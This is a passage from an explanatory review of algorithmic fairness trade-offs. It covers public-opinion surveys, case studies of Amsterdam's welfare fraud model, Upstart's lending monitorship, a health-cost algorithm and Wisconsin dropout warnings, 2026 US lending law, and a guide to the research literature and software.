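Newer evidence suggests such support is fragile. In one comparison in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people rated affirmative algorithms, which favor a disadvantaged group, about 2 points lower on fairness than algorithms described as fair. They rated affirmative algorithms only 0.25 points higher than discriminatory ones, which was not a statistically significant difference.

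### Choosing between accuracy and equality

Srivastava and colleagues also asked which of three algorithms would be morally preferable:

| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Participants gave accuracy more weight when the algorithm would predict skin cancer rather than flu symptoms, and when it would affect jail time rather than the amount of bail. But algorithm 3 is the worst of the three for both women and men, so choosing algorithm 1 over it does not imply indifference to women. Someone who cared only about the worse-off group would choose algorithm 2.

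The same difficulty affects a much newer survey, reported in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, 777 people in the United States took the survey through Prolific, another paid research website. Each person considered one of four decisions, and about 100 people per decision answered the question about fairness and accuracy. The four options for that question ranged from an algorithm that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct to one that favors nobody and is "highly incorrect".

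| Decision | Chose one of the two more accurate options | Chose the most accurate option, with strong bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences | 80% | 45% |
| Health insurance | 78% | 45% |
| Mortgages | 75% | 43% |
| Hiring | 68% | 37% |

These figures show that few people want an unbiased algorithm that gets most things wrong. They do not show how much accuracy people would give up to reduce bias, because the options contain no numbers. Bosri and colleagues chose hair color to avoid existing stereotypes, but this also removed the history of discrimination that makes race and gender matter. The word "favors" may have softened the bias further. Several participants thought favoring one group was better than marginalizing another, although a lender with a limited number of loans cannot do one without the other. Many also saw accuracy as part of fairness, because they regarded wrong decisions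 as unfair in themselves.

People's priorities varied more between types of decision when they had to choose between fairness and privacy. In one question, reducing bias made it easier for an employee to find out whether the training data included a particular person's sensitive information. The share of people who put fairness first was 76 percent for hiring, 63 percent for prison sentencing, 46 percent for insurance and 40 percent for mortgages. The type of decision may not be the only cause, because the sensitive information also differed. For example, it was criminal records in hiring and mental health in insurance. Studies in the review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) also found that people worry more about algorithmic fairness in some fields than in others.

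### Spanish speakers and food assistance

Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023), in *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, gave people options based on measured costs. GetCalFresh is a website that helps Californians apply for SNAP, the program formerly known as food stamps, and it finds applicants through Google ads. In San Diego County, 23 percent of adults below the poverty line mainly speak Spanish, but only about 7 percent of the applicants the ads brought in did. Reaching Spanish speakers costs more, so spending more on them means fewer applicants overall. The researchers ran ads in both languages and estimated the daily results of different budgets. The middle row below follows their assumption that results change in proportion to the budget:

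| Budget for Spanish ads | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total | Spanish-speaking share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 40% | 24.4 | 7 | 31.4 | 22% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Koenecke and colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans through Prolific and kept the 1,532 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each person chose between every pair of six budgets, making 15 choices. Some saw the frontier in the table, some saw one on which Spanish speakers cost less to reach, and the rest saw invented frontiers on which English speakers cost at least as much to reach as Spanish speakers. After adjusting the sample to match the US population, they estimated that 27 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans preferred the budget with the most applicants on the frontier in the table. On the frontier where Spanish speakers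 cost less, the figures were 26 and 46 percent. Some of the preference for the budget with the most applicants may have been a preference for English speakers, because Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to favor English speakers on the invented frontiers where doing so reduced the total number of applicants.

### From a choice to a weight

Researchers can use choices like these to estimate how much weight a person gives to each objective. Someone who prefers the 40 percent budget in the table to no Spanish ads is giving up 7.6 applicants to bring the Spanish-speaking share 14.6 percentage points closer to 23 percent. If each applicant counts as 1 and each point of the gap counts as a loss of w, then 14.6w must be more than 7.6, so w is above 0.52. If they would refuse to give up 15 applicants for the same improvement, w is below 1.03. Further choices narrow the range. Real answers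 are rarely this consistent, so researchers usually assume that people pick the better option more often when its advantage is larger, and then find the weight that makes the observed answers most likely.

The result depends on which objectives go into the formula. Suppose an English-speaking applicant counts as 1 and a Spanish-speaking one as v, whatever the final shares. Preferring the 40 percent budget to no Spanish ads then requires

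24.4 + 7v > 36 + 3v, or v > 2.9.

Preferring it to spending everything on Spanish ads requires

24.4 + 7v > 7 + 13v, or v < 2.9.

No value of v fits both choices, because fixed values can only favor one end of a straight frontier. Yet many of Koenecke and colleagues' participants chose a budget between the two ends. Kinney hopes to collect data on how well his weighted sums fit people's judgments. Such a sum can fit these intermediate choices if one of its terms is the gap between groups.

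Koenecke and colleagues also asked directly whether people would rather recruit one Spanish speaker or several English speakers, six in the case with the steeper trade-off and three in the other. Most people in both parties chose the English speakers. The researchers conclude that such questions are a poor guide to policy preferences. Part of the explanation may be that even on the steeper frontier, each additional Spanish speaker means only 2.9 fewer English speakers, not six. Someone who valued one Spanish-speaking applicant as much as four English-speaking ones would choose the six English speakers and still want more Spanish ads.

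### Interviews with parents and social workers

Surveys record choices but often miss the reasons for them. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed 12 parents and social workers about an algorithm that helps hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. Participants talked through their thinking as they used an interactive display:

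1. They compared pairs of cases without seeing the algorithm's predictions, and said whether both should get the same result.
2. They judged three rules for traits such as race and use of public assistance: ignoring the trait, equal rates of high-risk predictions, and equal error rates.
3. They looked at the predictions and pointed out any they thought unfair.
4. They examined how the algorithm performed for groups of their own choosing.

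The participants slightly preferred equal error rates, but in most scenarios they disagreed about which individual families should get the same result. Twelve people are too few to estimate what parents or social workers in general think. The disagreement still matters, because people who accept the same group criterion may have quite different cases in mind.

### How far to trust the answers

Differences in wording and presentation may explain much of the conflict between these studies. In the survey by Koenecke and colleagues, 56 percent of Democrats and 12 percent of Republicans favored affirmative action at work, while support for reaching Spanish speakers was far higher. *Effectiveness, efficiency, and equity tradeoffs in public programs* (2023) found that people generally judge public programs by intuition, without calculating explicit trade-offs, and that how they receive information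 probably affects how well they judge. A weight calculated from 15 quick choices can therefore suggest a more precise opinion than people actually hold.

It is hard to check whether participants understand what they are being asked. Harrison and colleagues report that most of their participants could tell valid from invalid conclusions about the charts, and that 54 percent got full marks on a short reasoning test. They left out equalized odds because it was too difficult to explain briefly, so the criteria in such surveys are partly chosen for being easy to describe. Koenecke and colleagues excluded nearly a quarter of their recruits, mostly to make sure the rest understood the task. Excluding them makes the answers more reliable, but people who struggle with percentages also apply for loans and food assistance, and their views may differ.

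Online samples are also unrepresentative. In Srivastava and colleagues' study, 74 percent of participants called themselves liberal, compared with 33 percent of Americans, and two thirds of participants were aged 25 to 40. In Bosri and colleagues' sample, 12 percent said they worked in machine learning. Statistical adjustment can correct for known differences in age or party, but not for unmeasured differences between people who take paid surveys and people who don't.

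The general public may also see a decision differently from the people it affects. Grgić-Hlača, Lima and colleagues (2022) found that people's political views and personal experience with bail influenced which facts about a defendant they thought it fair to use. Hosseini (2024), in *The Fairness Fair*, notes that fairness judgments often depend on whether people have something at stake, and asks whether someone satisfied with their own share would think the result fair as a bystander. Most of the surveys described here put people in the bystander's position. Koenecke and colleagues lacked the resources to survey in Spanish or to target SNAP recipients, who have the most direct interest in the ads.

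### Whether the majority should set the weights

One argument for following public opinion is that someone has to choose how to weigh the criteria, and a bank or software company has no special authority to decide how much a city should value equality. Srivastava and colleagues argue that a theory of fairness can benefit society only if it reflects people's sense of justice. Consulting the public can expose problems that designers miss. Cheng and colleagues describe a plan for new school start times in Boston that failed after its designers overlooked the burden on families with children at different schools. Surveys can also inform real decisions. After Koenecke and colleagues' study, GetCalFresh moved its ad budget roughly into line with the Spanish-speaking share of poor adults.

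The main objection is that a popular rule can be unfair. *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) criticizes researchers who present such surveys as purely descriptive while assuming that people are good enough judges of fairness to serve as "ground truth". The risk is greatest when the question is how much a majority should give up for a minority, because protection from discrimination would mean little if it depended on survey results. Some participants in Bosri and colleagues' study accepted bias because the algorithm would still be right for most people, and one white participant in Harrison and colleagues' study openly preferred the model that was more accurate for white defendants.

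A survey may also show no clear majority. On Koenecke and colleagues' frontier with the steeper trade-off, fewer than half of Republicans chose the budget with the most applicants as their favorite of the six. But about 58 percent of Republicans preferred that budget to the one closest to a 23 percent share when the two were paired. A politician could cite either figure as the party's view. Harrison and colleagues add that a decision made by a bare majority would leave many people unhappy, and that a choice between two models leaves out the option of using neither. In eight of their twelve versions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to both models.

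A public agency can still learn from surveys without treating them as votes. Surveys can show that a policy has little support, or that affected people care about something the designers left out. Officials can then choose weights within the limits of anti-discrimination law and be accountable for their choice. Harrison and colleagues recommend that data scientists disclose the trade-offs they have made, so that experts and the public can debate whether to use the model at all.

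## Trade-offs observed in deployed systems

### Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

In Amsterdam, caseworkers check every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first check. Officials wanted to run fewer investigations, find real problems in a larger share of them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

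Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the tests, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) covers the wider story. The city gave the reporters its code, but privacy law barred it from sharing individual files, so it ran their tests on its own records and returned only totals.

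The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age, and it flagged anyone with a score above 0.56. As its fairness criterion, the city chose an equal *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group (FP/total). Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The original model failed this test, and other metrics gave different pictures:

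| Metric | Dutch nationals | Non-Dutch nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse in the last. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60 percent of the others counted as worth investigating. With those base rates, equal false positive shares would not mean equal false positive rates. Among applicants not worth investigating, those who are non-Dutch would still be about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as those who are Dutch, because such applicants make up a smaller share of the non-Dutch group.

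In 2022 the city tried the model on recent applications, and staff rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women.

The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and it did the reverse among the rest. This weakens the link between the outcome and any fact correlated with nationality. The false positive shares became almost equal, but the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

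Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorems when it calls such side effects mathematically guaranteed. The theorems rule out closing every gap at once when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but changing a badly designed rule can often improve several metrics together. If the invented lender approved everyone in A and only the strong applicants in B, switching to its profit-maximizing rule would narrow the gaps in selection rates, false positive rates and positive predictive values.

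The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. The council argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It objected to scoring applicants at all, so no choice of fairness metric could have resolved its objection.

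The city went ahead. In the Dutch algorithm register, the City of Amsterdam listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach, citing its bias analysis, and said it would judge after the pilot whether the approach was better for residents. The pilot ran in the summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The disparities reversed:

| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
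|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | About equal | No correction attempted |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The cut-off score of 0.56 may be part of the reason. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Suppose that 7 percent of real applicants and half of the training cases warranted investigation, and that nothing else differed. The odds at the cut-off are 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Multiplying by the real odds of 7/93 gives 0.096, so a real applicant at the cut-off would have only about a 9 percent chance of warranting investigation. Lighthouse Reports conclude that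 a higher cut-off could have fixed the excess of flags but find the reversed bias harder to explain.

Chance may account for some of the 22 percent difference between the sexes. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of men, it would have wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 15 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 30 percent of men, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

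The official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot in November 2023, although the project team wanted another year. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, described this as "a bit like no decision".

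### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

Upstart, a lending platform in the United States, uses models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default or repay early, based partly on the borrower's education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center argued that lenders' use of educational data penalized graduates of historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed this but agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let an independent monitor, led by the law firm Relman Colfax, test its model.

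The monitor compared approval rates, a form of independence. It divided each protected group's approval rate by that of a control group, and looked for fairer models if the ratio was below 0.90 and the difference was statistically significant. Only the ratio for Black applicants fell below the threshold. The monitor found no sign that any single input was a proxy for race.

To find alternatives, the monitor varied the model's settings and tried leaving out different combinations of inputs. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the resulting models with Upstart's own. Upstart measures accuracy with a confidential error score, on which lower is better:

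| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 0.90 |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for Upstart's lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would gain from either model because it earns a fee on each accepted loan, while its partners would bear the direct losses. The profit figures depend on the assumption that Upstart's existing model is exactly right, but that model overpredicted defaults among past borrowers, so the real losses might be smaller. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default.

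The dispute was over how much extra error is acceptable. Upstart tests a model by repeatedly training it on part of its data and measuring the error on the rest. Over five rounds, the average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor reasoned that a company willing to launch a model with that much uncertainty should also accept an alternative whose average error was within 10 points of the original's. Model 2 meets this standard, but Model 4 does not.

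Upstart instead compares the two models on the same test data. Suppose Upstart's model has errors of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 on five tests, and an alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. Upstart's model averages 120 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 125 is within the monitor's range. But Upstart's method finds a clear difference, because the alternative is worse on every test.

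Upstart's method detects a difference better, but it does not show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's range is not a reliable measure of that either, because it depends on how much testing the company does. With 15 tests instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and an alternative that was 7 points worse would fail instead of passing, although its cost to the lenders would be the same.

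The monitor got better evidence from a test on later loans. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years as the training data but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five subsets of those 2019 loans. This suggests that small differences found during development can disappear in use. The test was imperfect, however, because the monitor had used later data to choose which inputs to leave out, and because the test covered only people who had received loans.

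Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2. By the final report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but not the range. In the parties' joint announcement, Upstart maintained that the monitor's approach would compromise accuracy. It also maintained that its own approach could substantially reduce disparities, a claim the monitor did not check.

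Relman Colfax warns that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if it must match the old one's performance exactly, because they built the old one to do well on that measure. Some lenders set a fixed tolerance instead. A company that would not rebuild a model after a 5 percent loss in performance, for example, might accept a fairer model with the same loss. This ties the tolerance to a loss the company already treats as unimportant, which seems a sounder basis than the number of tests.

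### Lending law in late 2026

The monitor's work assumed that US law can require a lender to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Federal regulation no longer supports that assumption for most loans unrelated to housing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and from 1977 its implementing rules, Regulation B, recognized an "effects test", or disparate-impact liability. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the test in April 2026. Its final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), argues that the act has no language about effects and that the old regulation relied only on legislative history. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups. Upstart had proposed such a program during its dispute with the monitor.

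Two lawsuits challenge the revised ECOA rule. *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) describes the first, whose plaintiffs include BLDS, a firm on the Upstart monitoring team. According to a later update (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Rouzer announced the second lawsuit on October 29 in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers in that case include the Legal Defense Fund. Lenders must follow the revised rule unless a court sets it aside.

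Mortgages are different because the Fair Housing Act also covers them, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the act allows disparate-impact claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, published a proposal in January on its own disparate-impact rule, but a regulation cannot overturn the Court's reading of the act. Federal enforcement is shrinking, however. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims in August.

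State law still gives many lenders a reason to look for fairer models. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending.

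### Predicting illness instead of cost

Amsterdam and Upstart both tried to make a model fairer without changing the outcome it predicted. In US health care, changing the predicted outcome made a larger difference. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programs that offer extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these algorithms at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

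The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs without using race. Patients in the top 3 percent of scores automatically qualified for consideration. Black and white patients with the same score had similar costs, so the score was close to meeting sufficiency for cost. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic consideration, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Predicted cost therefore understated their needs.

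Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection based on need. They replaced the healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a hospital cannot know in advance. The researchers also trained new models to predict different outcomes, with smaller but still large effects on who ranked in the top 3 percent:

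| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

None of these models had a fairness constraint. The model with the highest share of Black patients is also the best at finding the sickest patients, but the patients it selects are less expensive than those the other models select. An evaluator would therefore see a trade-off only if they measured performance by cost rather than by success in finding the sickest patients.

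The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the problem on national data covering about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a score combining predictions of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same score by 84 percent. Doctors can record only the illnesses they diagnose, so a count of conditions will also understate the needs of a group that sees doctors less often, though probably by less than cost does.

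### Wisconsin's dropout warnings and the need for comparison groups

Selecting the right people helps only if the program then does something useful for them. Wisconsin's education department has tried to reduce dropout with a statewide early warning system, which estimates each student's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. Schools decide how to respond. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) used nearly ten years of records to test whether the warnings had raised graduation rates.

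Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-offs between risk labels. These students have almost the same predicted risk, so a difference in their later graduation rates is good evidence of the label's effect. Comparing all high-risk students with all low-risk ones would not isolate that effect, because high-risk students are less likely to graduate whatever the school does. The system ranked students accurately by risk, but its effect on graduation was uncertain. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, and the data could not reliably rule out no improvement. The method also provides little evidence about students far from a cut-off, for whom a warning might matter more or less.

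Perdomo and colleagues question whether schools need individual scores, since dropout risk depends heavily on a student's school and district. If 40 of 100 students at one school and 5 of 100 at another are expected to drop out, supporting everyone at the first school would reach 40 of the 45 at risk without any individual predictions. They argue that targeting schools in this way can work as well as using individual scores, even if the scores are accurate and effective help exists. In that case, a more accurate or fairer score would do little to raise graduation rates.

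Without a comparison group like the one in Wisconsin, a case study can describe a system's errors but not its effect. Sources disagree about whether the Amsterdam pilot had one. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports say the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports are right, any change from earlier years could also reflect different applicants or investigators.

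The other cases have similar gaps. The monitor's figures for Upstart are estimates of what would have happened under a different model, and nobody knows whether the applicants Upstart rejected would have repaid. The health care study shows who would have been selected under a different target, but not whether the extra care would have made them healthier. The cases are also unrepresentative, because Amsterdam and Upstart allowed outsiders to examine their systems, and institutions that refuse may have larger disparities.

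Amsterdam could have compared the model with caseworkers fairly by randomly assigning each application to one or the other, and having investigators judge the flagged cases without knowing who had flagged them. This would have required far more applications than the roughly 1,600 in the pilot, most of which should not have led to an investigation. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 45 to 50 percent in the share of investigations that find a problem, the city would have needed about 1,600 investigations for each method.

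## Where the research is published and how to search it

Researchers who study these trade-offs publish in places that barely overlap. Computer scientists mostly present papers at annual conferences, while economists, lawyers and philosophers publish in journals, often years after posting a first draft online. Evidence about deployed systems may instead appear in reports by journalists, monitors and city governments, as it did for Amsterdam and Upstart.

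### Conferences, journals and preprints

Four conferences specialize in the effects of algorithms on society. FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, is the broadest and takes papers from law, philosophy and social science as well as computer science. It excludes work that does not engage deeply with the social side of computing, so purely mathematical results often go elsewhere. Authors can choose to publish only an abstract in the proceedings, which leaves them free to send the full paper to a journal. In that case, the full paper may be in a law review or on the author's website. Papers from 2018 to 2020 are under the conference's old name, FAT*.

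The call for AIES's *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026) describes AI as infrastructure that shapes government, work and social relations, and its organizers come from a similar mix of disciplines (AAAI, 2025). EAAMO's *Call for Participation* has separate tracks for theory, applied modeling, datasets and empirical studies, and its topics include social choice and fair division. FORC is the most mathematical of the four. Its latest volume, *7th Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing* (2026), is free to read and contains 22 papers chosen from 45 submissions. Ten have "privacy" in their titles, so a reader interested in fairness will need only a few, such as one on algorithmic lending and one on trade-offs between privacy, welfare and fairness.

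| Venue | Good for | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| FAccT | Audits, law, philosophy, theory tied to real systems | Next meets June 21–24, 2027 |
| AIES | Ethics and policy | Ninth conference, Malmö, October 2026 |
| EAAMO | Welfare, social choice, allocation, field studies | Sixth conference, Munich, November 2026 |
| FORC | Proofs about fairness, calibration and privacy | Seventh symposium, Harvard, June 2026 |
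| NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | New algorithms, benchmark experiments, theorems | Meet every year |
| *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* | Longer technical papers | Publish all year |
| *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* | Economic theory, evidence on discrimination | Publish regularly |
| *Management Science*, *Operations Research* | Fair allocation of scarce resources | Publish regularly |
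| *Noûs*, *Philosophical Studies*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* | Which criteria fairness requires | Publish regularly |
| Law reviews, such as the *Virginia Law Review* | Disparate impact, less discriminatory alternatives | Publish regularly |

The editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* left in 2024 to found the journal *Free & Equal*, so the kind of work the older journal used to publish may now appear in either.

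Most of the technical papers also appear on arXiv, a free preprint site that sorts papers into categories. The most useful are cs.LG and stat.ML for machine learning, cs.CY for computers and society, cs.GT for game theory and social choice, cs.HC for studies of what people think, and econ.TH and econ.EM for economic theory and econometrics. Some studies of how programmers apply fairness methods are in cs.SE, the software engineering category, so a search limited to machine learning would miss them. SSRN is a better place to look for drafts by lawyers and economists, and PhilPapers is better for philosophy.

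### Search terms

Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained of the field's "wildly inconsistent terminology and notation". The inconsistency is worse across disciplines, so one idea usually takes several searches:

| Idea | Terms in computer science | Terms in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| The same score or decision implies the same chance of the outcome | sufficiency, calibration within groups, predictive parity | outcome test (economics), differential prediction (testing) |
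| Equal selection rates | independence, demographic parity, statistical parity | disparate impact, adverse impact, four-fifths rule |
| Equal error rates | separation, equalized odds, error rate balance, classification parity | equal treatment of the equally qualified |
| What fairness costs | fairness-accuracy trade-off, cost of fairness | price of fairness, equity-efficiency trade-off |
| Other models that perform as well | model multiplicity, Rashomon set | less discriminatory alternative |
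| Similar treatment of similar people | individual fairness, Lipschitz condition | horizontal equity, treating like cases alike |
| Priority for the worst off | minimax fairness | maximin, difference principle |
| Best available compromises | Pareto front, multi-objective optimization | efficient frontier, multi-criteria decision analysis |

The terms in a row are related but not always interchangeable. In operations research, the *price of fairness* is the share of total benefit that a fair solution gives up. For the invented lender, equal selection rates have a price of 6/42, or 14 percent, if only profit counts as benefit. The *equity-efficiency trade-off* is broader and also covers taxes and public services. *Model multiplicity* means that many models can be about equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals. This is a reason to expect that a less discriminatory alternative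 exists, but a plaintiff still has to find one that serves the company's goal.

A single term can also have several meanings. In most technical papers, predictive parity means equal positive predictive values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it for equal chances at the same score, which is closer to calibration. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) uses the name for a formula that compares true positive rates. The safest check is to read what follows the vertical bar in the formula. If it is the true outcome and the group, the criterion belongs to separation; if it is the score or decision and the group, to sufficiency; and if it is only the group, to independence.

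Titles and dates change as well. Mitchell and colleagues' preprint became *Algorithmic Fairness: Choices, Assumptions, and Definitions* (2021). Menon and Williamson added "binary" to the title of *The cost of fairness in classification* when they published it in 2018. Recent papers cite Liang and colleagues' 2021 preprint as a work from 2026. Searching for the authors' surnames plus one distinctive word finds all the versions.

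### Textbooks, overviews and surveys

The standard textbook is *Fairness and machine learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (MIT Press, 2023), which is free online. Its nine chapters cover the fairness criteria, their moral basis, causality, US discrimination law, ways to test for discrimination, and datasets. No chapter is devoted to multi-objective optimization, welfare functions or social choice. The online text dates from November 2023, so its law chapter predates the 2026 change to lending rules. De Pin (2026) reviews the book and praises it as accessible and interdisciplinary.

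The Stanford Encyclopedia entry is the best introduction to the philosophical dispute. Unlike most technical papers, it covers complaints of unfairness that do not depend on comparing people. By its own account it is "bound to be incomplete" because the field draws on so many disciplines. Its formulas need checking, given the error in its definition of the false positive rate.

Mitchell and colleagues' 2021 article is the most careful guide to notation. It also lists the assumptions a designer makes before measuring fairness, such as which outcome to predict. Its main limitation is that it predates much of the work on whole trade-off frontiers. Raghavan's *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict* is short and needs little mathematics. It is mainly about group fairness, but it covers some responses to the impossibility theorems that longer surveys skip, including algorithms that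 pass some cases to a person.

*Towards fairness-aware multi-objective optimization* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) covers multi-objective methods and extends beyond prediction to problems such as dividing resources. Benítez-Peña and colleagues compare methods that pursue group and individual fairness together, and their annotated list of earlier surveys is a good index. The list includes a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues that sorted 341 studies by the stage at which they intervene. Besides the mislabeled formula, the paper by Benítez-Peña and colleagues gives a measure of equalized odds in which gaps of opposite sign cancel, so its equations need checking before anyone uses them in code.

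*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) has a section on optimizing accuracy, fair outcomes and fair procedures at once. It describes an experimental finding as an extension of Chouldechova's theorem, which is misleading because an experiment cannot extend a proof. Readers who want only the basic criteria and methods can use the much shorter *Fairness in machine learning: A Compact Survey* (2026). Readers interested in operations research can start with John Hooker's section on ethics and fairness in *Operational Research* (2023), an encyclopedic article by Petropoulos, Laporte and colleagues.

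### Software and data for reproducing a frontier

Fairlearn, a free Python library that began at Microsoft, includes the reductions method and group-specific cut-offs. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has a wider range of methods. Cruz and Hardt's error-parity package implements their adjustable version of post-processing, and Wilms and Heitz have published the code for their frontiers.

Programmers can compare frontiers from different methods with fairical, which accompanies an evaluation framework that Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025) published in the journal *Machine Learning for Biomedical Imaging*. MAMMOth, a European Union project, produced FairBench, a library that builds many fairness measures from common parts, and MAI-BIAS, which has a visual interface. The project ended in October 2025, so it is worth checking whether either tool is still being updated before relying on it.

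The folktables package downloads the census data behind ACSIncome, and ProPublica's COMPAS files are also public. Both datasets have the flaws of benchmark data explained earlier, but they are good enough for learning how a frontier behaves.

Readers can quickly test new code on the invented lender. If performance is measured by profit and unfairness by the gap in selection rates, the frontier should be a straight line from a profit of 42 at a gap of 30 points to a profit of 36 at no gap. A program that cannot choose randomly among applicants with the same score will report a profit of 16 at no gap, because it can equalize the rates only by approving everyone or refusing everyone.

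### Reading orders

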